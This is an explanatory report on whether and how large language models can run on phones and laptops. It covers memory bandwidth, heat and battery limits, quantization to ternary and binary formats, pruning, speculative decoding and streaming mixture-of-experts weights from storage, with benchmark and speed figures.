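Bandwidth is harder to increase because memory sits on separate chips, and data must pass through connections along the processor's edge. Data centres use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips next to the processor and joins them to it with thousands of wires. Ma and Patterson consider HBM infeasible for mobile devices. By their rough figures, one stack delivers about 1,640 GB/s and draws 40 watts, while a 16 GB module of the low-power memory used in phones delivers 51 GB/s and draws 3 watts.

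### Energy and heat

Moving data takes much more energy than calculating with it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that reading from main memory uses about 100 times as much energy as reading from memory on the processor chip.

Ma and Patterson's figures imply that phone memory delivers about 17 GB/s per watt. To write 10 tokens per second, a dense model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits would have to read 350 GB/s from memory. The memory alone would then use about 20 watts, which is the highest figure Artificial Analysis gives for a whole phone. Even a phone with enough memory to hold the model would therefore struggle to run it at a useful speed without overheating.

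Even a small model can heat a phone enough that the phone slows its processor. Tummalapalli and colleagues had two phones write the same long essay 20 times, with one-second pauses, using their 1.5-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The iPhone 16 Pro slowed from about 40 tokens per second to 23.7, and the Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed from 12.2 to about 10. The iPhone used 5 percent of its battery for the 20 essays, so a full charge would cover about 400. The Galaxy used 7 percent with its screen off. The researchers tested only one phone of each kind.

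*MNN-AECS* (2025) reports that in tests on three phones, 20 conversations used 6 to 25 percent of the battery in under 15 minutes, depending on the phone. It also reports that processors can reach 80°C.

Taking breaks doesn't seem to get around a phone's heat limit. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), a phone training a model slowed from 166 tokens per second to between 83 and 89. The researchers tried three schedules with pauses, and each got less done per hour than continuous training. Training uses more arithmetic than inference, so the exact figures don't carry over, but on any long task a phone's speed is limited by how fast its case can shed heat.

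### Designs that read less

Storing parameters in fewer bits is the most direct way to cut memory traffic. Developers can also shrink the KV cache, read fewer parameters per token, or generate more than one token from each read of the parameters.

Liquid AI designed its LFM2 models by testing candidates on a phone and a laptop and discarding those that were too slow or used too much memory. In the resulting 2.6-billion-parameter model, only 8 of the 30 layers use attention. The others use short convolutions, which combine each token with only the few before it, so they need no growing cache. By the formula above, a 32,768-token conversation takes about 0.5 GB of cache, compared with 2 GB if every layer used attention.

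The benefit shows up mainly in longer conversations. On the Galaxy S25, *LFM2 Technical Report* gives these writing speeds in tokens per second:

| Model | After about 1,000 tokens | After about 4,000 tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-2.6B | 33.8 | 30.0 | −11% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.2 | 15.8 | −35% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.3 | 17.9 | −2% |

LFM2 is faster than Llama at 1,000 tokens mostly because it is smaller. Adjusted for parameter count, it is about 13 percent faster at that length and over 50 percent faster at 4,000 tokens. These measurements come from LFM2's developer, but they also show that Google's Gemma 3 slows down even less as the text gets longer. Gemma gets a similar benefit by restricting most of its attention layers to recent text.

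Liquid AI's mixture-of-experts version has 8.3 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active. It generated 48.6 tokens per second on the same phone, faster than the 2.6-billion-parameter dense model, but it needs about three times as much memory. It processed prompts more slowly, at 85 tokens per second compared with the dense model's 143, though Liquid AI expects better software to improve this.

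Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic units. A small, fast "draft" model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the predictions in one pass, much as it would process a prompt. The program keeps the predictions before the first one that fails, then adds one token from the large model. The standard checking method leaves the quality of the text unchanged.

If each guess has an independent chance *a* of passing and the draft model makes *k* guesses, the average yield is:

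**tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)**

With four guesses, each read of the large model yields about 3.4 tokens if each guess has an 80 percent chance of passing, and 1.9 if the chance is 50 percent. If each guess takes 5 percent as long as a pass through the large model, generation is about 2.8 or 1.6 times as fast, respectively. The method therefore works best on predictable text, such as routine computer code. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B Q4 MTPLX*, which describes a version of the 27-billion-parameter model set up for speculative decoding on Macs, likewise says that the speed depends on the task.

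A busy data centre gains less from speculative decoding because batching already keeps its arithmetic units occupied. Mixture-of-experts models may also gain less, since the guessed tokens can use different experts, which means the processor has to read more parameters. The draft model takes up memory of its own, so speculative decoding can speed up a model that already fits on a device but can't help a larger one fit.

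## How far can a given model be compressed?

Engineers can compress a model by quantization or by pruning, which deletes some of its parameters. Quantization saves far more space and can shrink a model to less than a tenth of its original size, but the loss of ability varies a lot by task.

### How rounding works

A quantization program splits the model's parameters into small groups, usually of 64 or 128. For each group, it chooses a number called a scale, based on how large the group's parameters are. It divides each parameter by the scale and rounds the result to the nearest of a few allowed levels. The file stores a short code for each parameter's level and one scale per group. To run the model, the device multiplies each level by its group's scale, which gives roughly the original parameter.

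The table does this for a group of six made-up parameters. The 4-bit version allows whole numbers from −7 to 7, the ternary version −1, 0 and 1, and the binary version only −1 and 1.

| Original | 4-bit (scale 0.10) | Ternary (scale 0.50) | Binary (scale 0.36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4 → 0.40 | 1 → 0.50 | 1 → 0.36 |
| −0.11 | −1 → −0.10 | 0 → 0 | −1 → −0.36 |
| 0.04 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0.36 |
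| −0.70 | −7 → −0.70 | −1 → −0.50 | −1 → −0.36 |
| 0.28 | 3 → 0.30 | 1 → 0.50 | 1 → 0.36 |
| 0.63 | 6 → 0.60 | 1 → 0.50 | 1 → 0.36 |
| **Average error** | **0.02** | **0.13** | **0.22** |

The original numbers have an average size of 0.36, so 4-bit rounding changes them by about 6 percent and binary rounding by about 60 percent. A model can still work with errors that large, partly because each layer adds up thousands of products and many of the errors cancel.

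Groups are small because one unusually large parameter spoils the scale for its neighbours. If the −0.70 in the example were −7.0, the 4-bit scale would have to be 1.0, and four of the other five numbers would round to zero. But every group needs its own scale, which takes up memory too:

**effective bits per parameter = bits per code + bits per scale ÷ group size**

A 4-bit format takes 4.25 bits per weight when each group of 64 weights shares a 16-bit scale, as Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *1-Bit Wonder*. A binary format with groups of 128 takes 1.125 bits. A ternary format with the same group size takes at least 1.71 bits, because a choice among three values carries about 1.58 bits of information and the scale adds 0.125.

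Most software uses more than that because giving each ternary value two bits is simplest. That brings the total to 2.125 bits, according to *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026). Packing five ternary values into each byte would cut it to 1.75, but unpacking them takes extra work.

Labels such as "2-bit" can also mislead, and file size in gigabytes is a safer guide, because developers often leave the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. A popular "2-bit" version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B averages 2.8 bits, according to PrismML's *Ternary-Bonsai-27B-gguf*, the documentation for a rival compressed version. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a "1.58-bit" model that takes up about 6.47 bits per parameter on disk. The model's table for turning 248,320 different tokens into numbers is still at 16 bits.

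### Rounding after training and rounding during it

The easiest approach is to round the parameters of a finished model. Better methods do more than round each one separately. GPTQ, for example, rounds one column of a layer's parameters at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) say in *ThinkBit* that simple formats with one scale per group of parameters are already close to lossless above three bits per parameter.

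Below that, developers usually need quantization-aware training. The training program makes predictions with rounded parameters but keeps a precise copy of each one, which it adjusts in small steps. When a copy moves past the halfway point between two levels, the rounded parameter switches to the next level. The model thus learns to work with the rounding. This takes more computation than ordinary training because the program does the rounding on top of the usual high-precision arithmetic.

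Low-precision training also rounds the intermediate results that pass between layers. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that this can make training itself cheaper if the chips support arithmetic at that precision.

BitNet is the best-known attempt to train models from the start to use very few bits per parameter. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2023 with binary parameters, and Ma and colleagues followed in 2024 with a ternary version. Both groups reported little or no loss in quality. Maskey and colleagues object that this conclusion relied mainly on how well the models predicted text, which is a poor guide to how well they write answers.

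Their own experiment supports BitNet's approach anyway. They trained three models that take up about the same memory: one with 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, one with 12 billion at 4 bits and one with 31 billion at 1 bit. The 1-bit model did best on tasks that required writing an answer. A formula they fitted to many smaller training runs suggests why:

**effective parameters = parameters × (1 − e^(−bits ÷ 3.32))**

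At 1.25 bits, a parameter contributes about 31 percent as much as a full-precision one but takes up only 8 percent of the memory. By this formula, the 31-billion-parameter model is equivalent to one with 9.7 billion full-precision parameters, the 12-billion one to 8.7 billion, and the 4-billion one to just under 4 billion.

For a device with a fixed amount of memory, a big model at low precision looks better than a small one at high precision, although the big model costs more to train and needs more arithmetic per token. The formula behind this comparison comes from models with at most 3.9 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens, both tiny by current standards.

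### One model from 54 GB to 3.9 GB

Few developers of leading open-weight models train them this way, so most people who want a very small version have to compress an existing model. The company PrismML compressed Qwen3.6-27B and released the results in July 2026 as Bonsai 27B.

The original takes about 54 GB at 16 bits per weight. A good 4-bit version takes 17.6 GB because it actually averages 5.2 bits per weight, while the smaller 4-bit version in the laptop tests above takes 15 GB. PrismML's ternary version would take 5.9 GB with perfect packing but takes 7.2 GB in practice. Its binary version takes 3.9 GB.

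PrismML tested the models on 15 benchmarks, letting them reason at length before answering. The 4-bit version scored 84.99 on average and the original 85.07, a difference too small to matter. The table gives the scores for PrismML's own versions, taken from the documentation and PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026).

| Skill | 16 bits | Ternary | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
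| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Using tools | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Understanding images | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |
| **All 15 benchmarks** | **85.1** | **80.5** | **76.1** |

PrismML says the ternary version retains 95 percent of the original's ability and the binary version 90 percent. But if the scores are percentages of correct answers, the ternary version makes about 31 percent more mistakes than the original, and the binary version 60 percent more.

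Only the binary version fits on a phone. An iPhone with 12 GB of memory lets an app use about 6 GB, which is too little for the ternary version. The binary version leaves about 2 GB for the KV cache and other working data. Based on PrismML's memory measurements on computers, that is enough for a conversation of perhaps 50,000 tokens if the cache is also compressed to 4 bits.

Compression also speeds the model up, but by less than it reduces the bytes read. On an M5 Max laptop, PrismML reports up to 58 tokens per second for the ternary version and 87 for the binary one. The 4-bit version in the laptop tests above ran at 30.6. The binary version is 2.8 times as fast as the 4-bit one and reads about a quarter as many bytes per token.

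In an independent test, researchers at Texas A&M and Apple compared the binary model with the 16-bit original on four coding benchmarks (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026, *Fewer Bits, More Tries*).

| Benchmark | 16 bits | Binary | Binary, best of a few tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 89.3% | 85.5% | 91.5% (2 tries) |
| MBPP+ | 77.2% | 68.9% | 79.8% (4 tries) |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.8% | 14.6% | 20.9% (2 tries) |
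| BigCodeBench | 26.7% | 19.2% | 29.9% (2 tries) |

The average loss on one try is 5.5 points, slightly less than the 6.8 points PrismML found for coding, so the company's figures hold up here. (The LiveCodeBench scores are far below PrismML's for both models, presumably because of a different setup that involved less reasoning.)

In the last column, the compressed model wrote several programs and the computer picked one by running some of the benchmark's tests on them. With two to four tries, it beat the original's single try. When both models had 50 tries, the shares of problems they solved at least once differed by at most 1.5 points. Galanti and colleagues conclude that compression mostly made the model less reliable but left it able to solve the same problems.

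Extra tries add little time on a personal device because they use arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. On an M5 Pro laptop, four tries with the binary model took less time than one with the original model, but on an older M3 Max they took longer. The method also requires a way to tell good answers from bad ones, which is often possible for code but much harder for an essay or a question of fact.

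### Do heavily trained models compress worse?

Kumar and colleagues warned that training a model on far more text than the Chinchilla recipe suggests could make it harder to compress. They trained 465 small models at various precisions, rounded them after training, and found that the damage followed a simple pattern:

**extra loss ∝ (training tokens^a ÷ parameters^b) × e^(−bits ÷ c)**

The constants a and b are similar, so the damage depends mainly on the number of training tokens per parameter. The damage also grows exponentially as the number of bits per parameter falls. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more text packs more information into each parameter, so disturbing a parameter destroys more information. Past a certain point, further training makes the rounded model worse.

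This would be a problem for personal devices, since the models small enough to fit on them are usually trained on the most data for their size. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that the amount of training text is not the main cause of the damage from rounding. They rounded the parameters of hundreds of saved versions of models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, to 3 or 4 bits. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage stayed fairly steady for about ten trillion tokens. It rose sharply only when the developers lowered the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, as developers usually do near the end of training.

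They then trained their own small models on 10 to 100 billion tokens. Once the learning rate had come down, rounding degraded all of the models about equally, regardless of how much text they had been trained on. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the models trained for longer also had a different learning-rate schedule, which made the two effects hard to separate.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues have the better evidence, because it includes models of the size people use. Their result also suggests that developers could choose a learning-rate schedule with compression in mind, or average several versions of a model, which reduced the damage in their tests. They didn't go below 3 bits, however, so it remains unclear how much heavy training matters for ternary and binary models.

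### Pruning

Pruning deletes the parameters that seem to matter least. In a mixture-of-experts model, the obvious candidates are whole experts. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.5-88B* describes a version of a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model with 180 experts per layer instead of 256, which reduces its size at 16 bits from about 244 GB to 175 GB. 0xSero's *Qwen3.5-99B* describes a milder cut that leaves 99 billion parameters, or 198 GB at 16 bits.

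Neither saves nearly as much as going from 16 bits to 4, but the savings multiply. At 4 bits, the 88-billion-parameter version would take about 44 GB and the original 61 GB. The milder version uses 10 billion parameters per token, like the original, so pruning experts saves memory but does little for speed.

### Do the usual tests hide the damage?

A common objection to results like PrismML's is that the tests are too easy. A model that scores 99 percent on a test could lose a good deal of ability before its score dropped. The usual averages also give little weight to long tasks and obscure facts, where a compressed model is most likely to fail.

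The popular "2-bit" version of Qwen3.6-27B scores 88.9 on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 93.4 for the original. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition that requires long chains of reasoning, its score falls from 93.3 to 57.5. Someone who tried this version on a few quick questions would probably not notice anything wrong.

Sukthanker and Cameron, of Microsoft, found the same pattern in PrismML's smaller models. The ternary Bonsai 8B lost only 4 points on the average of seven short-answer tests, but its AIME score fell from 71.2 to 24.4. The binary version scored 12.6 on AIME.

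Small models that have been heavily compressed often fail because they never finish their reasoning. On another mathematics test, Qwen3-1.7B finished reasoning on 99 percent of problems at 16 bits, but versions at about two bits finished on only 55 to 88 percent. Small errors also add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake 61 percent of the time, but if its accuracy per step falls to 98 percent, it will do so only 36 percent of the time.

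Larger models lose less accuracy when compressed. Sukthanker and Cameron used their own method to compress three Qwen models to between 2 and 2.5 bits per parameter. On AIME, the model with 1.7 billion parameters lost 29 points, the one with 8 billion lost 24, and the one with 14 billion lost 16. PrismML's ternary model with 27 billion parameters lost 6 points on AIME 2026.

Better training also helps. When Sukthanker and Cameron trained their compressed 8-billion-parameter model further on complete examples of long reasoning, its AIME score rose from 28.8 to 46.9 with no increase in size. So part of the damage to long reasoning comes from how developers compress models, and that part may well shrink as methods improve.

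Lost facts are probably harder to recover. A 3.9 GB file can't hold as much information as a 54 GB one, and retrying doesn't help a model that no longer stores the answer. In PrismML's tests, the binary version lost 9.7 points on knowledge and reasoning but only 3.6 on mathematics, although mathematics scores near 100 can hide some of the loss. Even the ternary version made nearly twice as many mistakes as the original on MMLU-Redux, which covers widely taught subjects. None of the 15 benchmarks is designed to test obscure facts, where the losses could be greater.

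Compressing a larger model isn't always the best use of memory, either. Qwen3-0.6B at 8 bits takes 0.64 GB and scored 76.0 on the mathematics test MATH-500, while Sukthanker and Cameron's compressed 1.7-billion-parameter model takes 0.52 GB and scored 73.0. At this size, a model with fewer parameters at higher precision is about as good.

The table compares memory saved with ability lost. PrismML reported the figures for the 27-billion-parameter model, whose broad average covers 15 benchmarks. Sukthanker and Cameron reported those for the smaller models, whose broad averages cover seven short-answer tests. A dash means the source gives no separate AIME score.

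| Model | Compressed version | Size | Memory saved | Points lost, broad average | Points lost, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (54 GB) | "4-bit" | 17.6 GB | 36 GB | 0.1 | – |
| | "2-bit" | 9.4 GB | 45 GB | 12.3 | 36 |
| | Ternary Bonsai | 7.2 GB | 47 GB | 4.6 | 6 |
| | Binary Bonsai | 3.9 GB | 50 GB | 9.0 | – |
| Qwen3-14B (29.5 GB) | ThinkBit | 3.7 GB | 26 GB | 4.4 | 16 |
| Qwen3-8B (16.4 GB) | ThinkBit | 2.1 GB | 14 GB | 4.9 | 24 |
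| | Ternary Bonsai | 2.2 GB | 14 GB | 4.2 | 47 |
| | Binary Bonsai | 1.2 GB | 15 GB | 8.7 | 59 |

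## Can a model the size of GPT-3 or PaLM run on a laptop or phone?

OpenAI and Google never released the parameters of GPT-3 or PaLM, so nobody else can test whether the models run on a laptop or phone. But their sizes are public, so we can use the storage rule to calculate how much memory they would need.

The table lists each model's size at 16 bits per parameter, at the 4 bits most people use at home, and at the 1.125 bits of a binary format. It also lists the smallest device from the end of 2026 with enough memory, and that device's speed ceiling, which is its memory bandwidth divided by the model's size.

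| Model | Bits | Size | Smallest device that can hold it | Ceiling (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 16 | 350 GB | Desktop with 512 GB | 3.4 |
| | 4 | 87.5 GB | Laptop with 128 GB | 7.0 |
| | 1.125 | 25 GB | Laptop with 32 GB | 6.9 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 16 | 1,080 GB | None | – |
| | 4 | 270 GB | Desktop with 512 GB | 4.4 |
| | 1.125 | 76 GB | Laptop with 128 GB | 8.1 |

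Slightly older machines could already hold these models at 4 bits per parameter, GPT-3 on a laptop and PaLM on a desktop. YugaTech's *Apple Mac Studio (2025)* lists a memory bandwidth of 546 GB/s for the M4 Max chip, which Apple also sold in laptops with 128 GB of memory, and 819 GB/s for a desktop with 512 GB. Those bandwidths limit GPT-3 to about 6 tokens per second on the laptop and PaLM to about 3 on the desktop.

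Actual speeds would be lower. Hugging Face reports that dense models with 70 billion parameters, which read about 40 GB per token at 4 bits, run at 8 to 12 tokens per second on an M4 Max. GPT-3 would read 2.2 times as much per token, so it should run at about 4 to 5 tokens per second, roughly the speed at which people read. PaLM would be slower.

The desktop is also expensive. The newest version started at $22,299 in November 2026, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*.

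GPT-3 would need up to 9.7 GB of extra memory for a conversation. Each of its 96 layers has 96 attention heads, and every head keeps its own keys and values. By the cache formula, these take 4.7 MB per token at 16 bits, and GPT-3's window holds 2,048 tokens. The 128 GB laptop has room for this if the parameters are stored at 4 bits. The 32 GB laptop doesn't, even with binary parameters, unless the program compresses the cache too. PaLM's heads share one set of keys and values, so a conversation of the same length would take only about 0.25 GB.

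The binary rows are the most speculative because nobody has shown how much ability GPT-3 or PaLM would lose at 1.125 bits. The 4-bit rows are much more reliable.

### What a phone would need

A phone with 12 GB of memory can't hold either model in any of these formats. An iPhone with that much memory lets an app use about 6 GB, and binary GPT-3 takes four times as much, not counting the cache. If the operating system and other apps kept their current 6 GB, a phone would need at least 32 GB for binary GPT-3, over 80 GB for binary PaLM, and about 95 GB for 4-bit GPT-3.

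The phone would also need faster memory. At the iPhone 18 Pro's estimated 115 GB/s, GPT-3 could generate at most 4.7 tokens per second with binary weights and 1.3 with 4-bit weights. Generating 10 tokens per second with 4-bit weights would take 875 GB/s, more than the best MacBook Pro offers. Current phone memory delivers about 17 GB/s per watt, so the memory alone would draw around 50 watts, making the phone far too hot.

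### Mixture-of-experts models of the same size

Anyone building a model the size of GPT-3 or PaLM for home use today would choose a mixture-of-experts design, which needs as much memory but reads only a small part of it for each token.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them per token. Hugging Face reports that it generates 40 to 60 tokens per second on an M4 Max, about five times the speed of the dense 70-billion-parameter models.

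That is still well below the ceiling. At about 4 bits each, 5.1 billion parameters take up roughly 2.7 GB, which the chip could read 200 times a second. When the chip reads so little per token, other steps, such as choosing experts and starting many small calculations, take up a larger share of the time, so the speed formula is a poor guide for very sparse models.

A model closer to PaLM's size can also fit on a high-memory laptop if it is compressed more heavily. In the Hacker News discussion *Flash-MoE*, a user called tarruda describes running Qwen3.5-397B at about 2.5 bits per parameter, which reduces it to about 124 GB, just small enough for a machine with 128 GB of memory. The model generated about 20 tokens per second on an M1 Ultra, a desktop chip several years old.

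These speeds are for generating text, but a large model can also take a long time to process a prompt. Marzuki (2026), in *qMLX*, reports waiting three to five minutes for the first token of a reply after adding a question to a 50,000-token conversation on a Mac Studio. The software may have caused some of this delay, since a program that saves its KV cache correctly only has to process the new question, and Marzuki spent three weeks fixing cache problems.

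### How to run a model from storage

The calculations so far assume that the whole model sits in memory, but a program can also leave parameters in storage and load them as it needs them. The time this takes has a minimum:

**seconds per token ≥ bytes read from storage per token ÷ storage speed**

A dense model runs very slowly when part of it has to be read from a drive for every token. Suppose a laptop with 48 GB of memory keeps 40 GB of 4-bit GPT-3 loaded and reads the other 47.5 GB from a very fast drive, at 17.5 GB/s. Each token takes at least 2.7 seconds, or 13 seconds for PaLM.

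In *LLM in a flash* (2023), Alizadeh, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple looked for ways to read less data from flash, the memory chips that phones and laptops use for storage. Their main test used OPT 6.7B, an older model that takes up 13.4 GB at 16 bits, on a laptop chip with about half that much memory available.

Their method works because many of OPT's calculations come out as zero. About two-thirds of the model consists of feed-forward layers, in which thousands of small units called neurons each compute a number. OPT uses a function called ReLU to turn negative results into zero. For each token, about 97 percent of the neurons output zero, so the program can skip the parameters that would multiply those zeros.

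Alizadeh and colleagues combined four steps:

- They kept the attention layers, about a third of the model, in memory all the time.
- They trained a small predictor for each layer to guess which neurons would be active, so that the program could load only those.
- They kept the neurons that the last few tokens had used, because the next token often needs many of the same ones.
- They stored the two sets of parameters belonging to each neuron side by side. The drive could then fetch both in one read, which is faster than two smaller reads.

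The table shows how much each change helped. The first two rows are theoretical best cases for simpler methods.

| Method | Read per token | Read speed | Reading time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole model | 13.4 GB | 6.1 GB/s | 2,196 ms |
| Keep half the model in memory | 6.7 GB | 6.1 GB/s | 1,090 ms |
| Load only the predicted neurons | 0.9 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 738 ms |
| Also keep recently used neurons | 0.2 GB | 1.25 GB/s | 164 ms |
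| Also store each neuron's parameters together | 0.2 GB | 2.25 GB/s | 87 ms |

Prediction cut the amount of data by 87 percent but the time by only a third, because the drive fetches scattered pieces much more slowly than one long block. That is also why the last step helped so much without reducing the data.

With the arithmetic included, the laptop's graphics processor sped up from 0.4 to 1.8 tokens per second. A desktop with a gaming graphics card reached about 12. The predictors barely changed the model's scores on three short tests.

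The method has serious limits. The program could skip much less of GPT-3 or PaLM, because their activation functions are smoother than ReLU and rarely output exactly zero. Alizadeh and colleagues had to replace the function in Falcon 7B and Llama 2 7B and then train the models further. They tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and the models were only about twice as large as the available memory. Their sparse model drew less power than an ordinary one of similar size but used more energy in total because it took longer to generate text.

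### Streaming experts

Mixture-of-experts models suit this approach much better. Their router already chooses which parameters to use, so the program doesn't need a separate predictor. Each expert is also a large block, which a drive can read efficiently.

In March 2026, Daniel Woods used this method to run Qwen3.5-397B on a 48 GB laptop. *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* (Willison, 2026) says Woods gave the Apple paper to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which ran 90 experiments to find the fastest version.

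The 5.74 tokens per second that Woods first reported came from a version with experts stored at 2 bits per parameter. It looked fine in simple tests but couldn't reliably use tools. A tool call has to follow an exact format, and the model kept writing backslashes where it needed quotation marks. Woods switched to 4 bits, which fixed the problem but slowed the model to 4.36 tokens per second.

fiveangle, in *Flashchat*, a copy of Woods's project with its documentation, explains where the time goes. The parts of the model that every token needs take up 5.5 GB and stay in memory. The experts stay on the drive, and the program loads four of them for each of the 60 layers. At about 6.75 MB per expert, that comes to 1.6 GB per token. The operating system keeps recently used experts in spare memory, and about 71 percent of requests find their expert there.

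In the published timings, each layer takes 4.28 milliseconds, including 2.41 milliseconds to load experts. Loading therefore takes over half the time, even with one of the fastest laptop drives and most experts already in memory.

The speed depends heavily on using four experts per layer instead of the usual ten. If loading time grows in proportion to the number of experts, ten would take about 6 milliseconds per layer, and the speed would fall to about 2 tokens per second. Woods reported that quality dropped sharply only at three experts, but Willison calls the description of the quality tests "quite thin".

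Many attempts to speed up the program failed. Predicting which experts the next token would need made it 18 percent slower, because most guesses were wrong and the drive spent time reading experts that weren't needed. Speculative decoding didn't help, because each guessed token needed its own experts.

Within days, other people had tried the method on different devices. The table gives the results Willison collected and Woods's own. A dash means the source gives no figure.

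| Model | Device | Memory | Bits (experts) | Tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | MacBook Pro, M3 Max | 48 GB | 2 | 5.74 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | MacBook Pro, M3 Max | 48 GB | 4 | 4.36 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | iPhone 17 Pro | 12 GB | – | 0.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | MacBook Pro, M2 Max | 96 GB | – | – |
| Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | M4 Max | 128 GB | – | 1.7 |

Kimi K2.5 has nearly twice as many parameters as PaLM. At 4 bits each, its parameters would take up 500 GB, about five times the memory of the smaller machine that ran it.

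In an even more extreme case in July, a program ran a 1.5 TB model with only 25 GB of memory, though slowly, according to Ferreira (2026) in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*.

The phone did run the model, but too slowly to be much use. Sohail, in *iPhone 17 Pro Successfully Demonstrated Running A 400B Large Language Model*, describes a video of the run and calls the speed "dreadfully slow". At 0.6 tokens per second, a 256-token reply takes seven minutes, and a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering would need more than four and a half hours. Even the 4-bit laptop version would need 38 minutes to generate those 10,000 tokens.

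Long prompts would also delay the reply. Each token uses only a few experts in each layer, but a thousand tokens together probably use most of them. Before it could start replying, the laptop would then have to read most of the 209 GB model, which would take around 12 seconds at the drive's full speed.

Different hardware might eventually remove the bottleneck. *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026) proposes doing the calculations inside the storage chips so the parameters don't have to move. It reports cutting the delay by a factor of 3.1 for short texts and 4.4 for long ones. But such chips wear out after a limited number of writes and are poor at high-precision arithmetic.

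### Edge0's models for laptops and phones

In November 2026, a company called Edge0 announced a fast version of this kind of model. Edge0 (2026) says that its Edge0-145B, which has 145 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active, writes more than 80 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro and uses at most 29 GB of memory. If so, a laptop can run a model nearly the size of GPT-3 many times faster than people read.

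The experts the model uses most often stay in the graphics processor's memory. A library of experts, about 40 GB, stays in the computer's main memory. Another 48 GB of "vocabulary data" stays on the drive, where the program looks up the entries it needs.

The 29 GB figure is hard to reconcile with the 40 GB library, because a MacBook has one pool of memory and both should count toward the same total. If the 29 GB excludes the library, the laptop needs about 69 GB. If it includes the library, part of the library must be stored elsewhere. Perhaps the 29 GB covers only the memory used by the graphics processor.

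*Edge0-145B* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a 48 GB laptop as an example but doesn't report how much memory its test laptop had.

Such figures can be misleading. Woods's program, for example, uses only about 6 GB of memory itself, but the operating system uses about 35 GB more to cache recently used experts. A laptop with 8 GB could run the same program, but it would have to read far more from the drive.

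The claimed speed of 80 tokens per second is at least possible. At 4 bits each, 10 billion active parameters take up 5 GB, so reading them for every token would require about 400 GB/s. The best MacBook Pro reads its memory at 614 GB/s, and Edge0 also uses speculative decoding, which lowers the requirement. But no laptop drive comes close to 400 GB/s, so nearly all the experts in use must already be in memory. A buyer would probably need a laptop with well over 29 GB of memory.

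Edge0 also says the laptop typically draws about 120 watts. At that rate, a 100 watt-hour battery, about the largest that laptops have, would last 50 minutes.

Cornelißen treats Edge0's results as claims until someone else has measured them. Most of the benchmark scores come from the company's own tests, and it had not yet published its technical report. No independent speed or memory test seems to have appeared by early December.

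A separate project, carloslfu's *slotstream*, gives the general idea some outside support. Edge0 built its model on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and *slotstream* streams that Alibaba model from storage on Macs with much less memory than the 104 GB the model takes up at 4 bits.

Edge0 offers a 35-billion-parameter model for phones. The company says the model generates more than 37 tokens per second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max and uses about 2.5 GB of memory. According to *edge0* (2026), a description on a Korean developer forum, the model is based on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and keeps its experts in storage. It has 40 layers with 256 experts each. At 4 bits, each layer's experts take up about 310 MB, for a total of over 12 GB.

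This is much easier than running the 397-billion-parameter model. Each expert is about 1.2 MB. If the phone uses four experts per layer, as the settings suggest, it needs about 0.2 GB of experts per token, an eighth of what Woods's laptop needs.

That makes a large speed-up over 0.6 tokens per second believable, but 37 tokens per second would still require supplying about 7 GB of experts every second. Edge0 didn't state in its announcement how long a phone can keep that up without overheating. If the claim holds up, phones can run models several times larger than their memory would normally allow, though these models would still be a fifth of GPT-3's size.

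### Why size says little about ability

Going by size alone, a desktop with 512 GB of memory could run PaLM at about 3 tokens per second, and a laptop with 128 GB could run GPT-3 at about 5. Mixture-of-experts models of similar size run several times faster on the same machines. Phones can't run a model of either size at a useful speed.

But a model's size is a poor guide to what it can do. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 44 percent and PaLM about 69 percent. The 2.5-bit version of Qwen3.5-397B scored 88 percent in tarruda's test, though it has fewer parameters than PaLM and needs less than half the memory PaLM would at 4 bits. The test conditions differed, but not enough to explain a gap that large.

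One reason is that GPT-3 was trained on too little text for its size, as the Chinchilla results showed. Developers have also learned to choose better text and to train models to reason before they answer.

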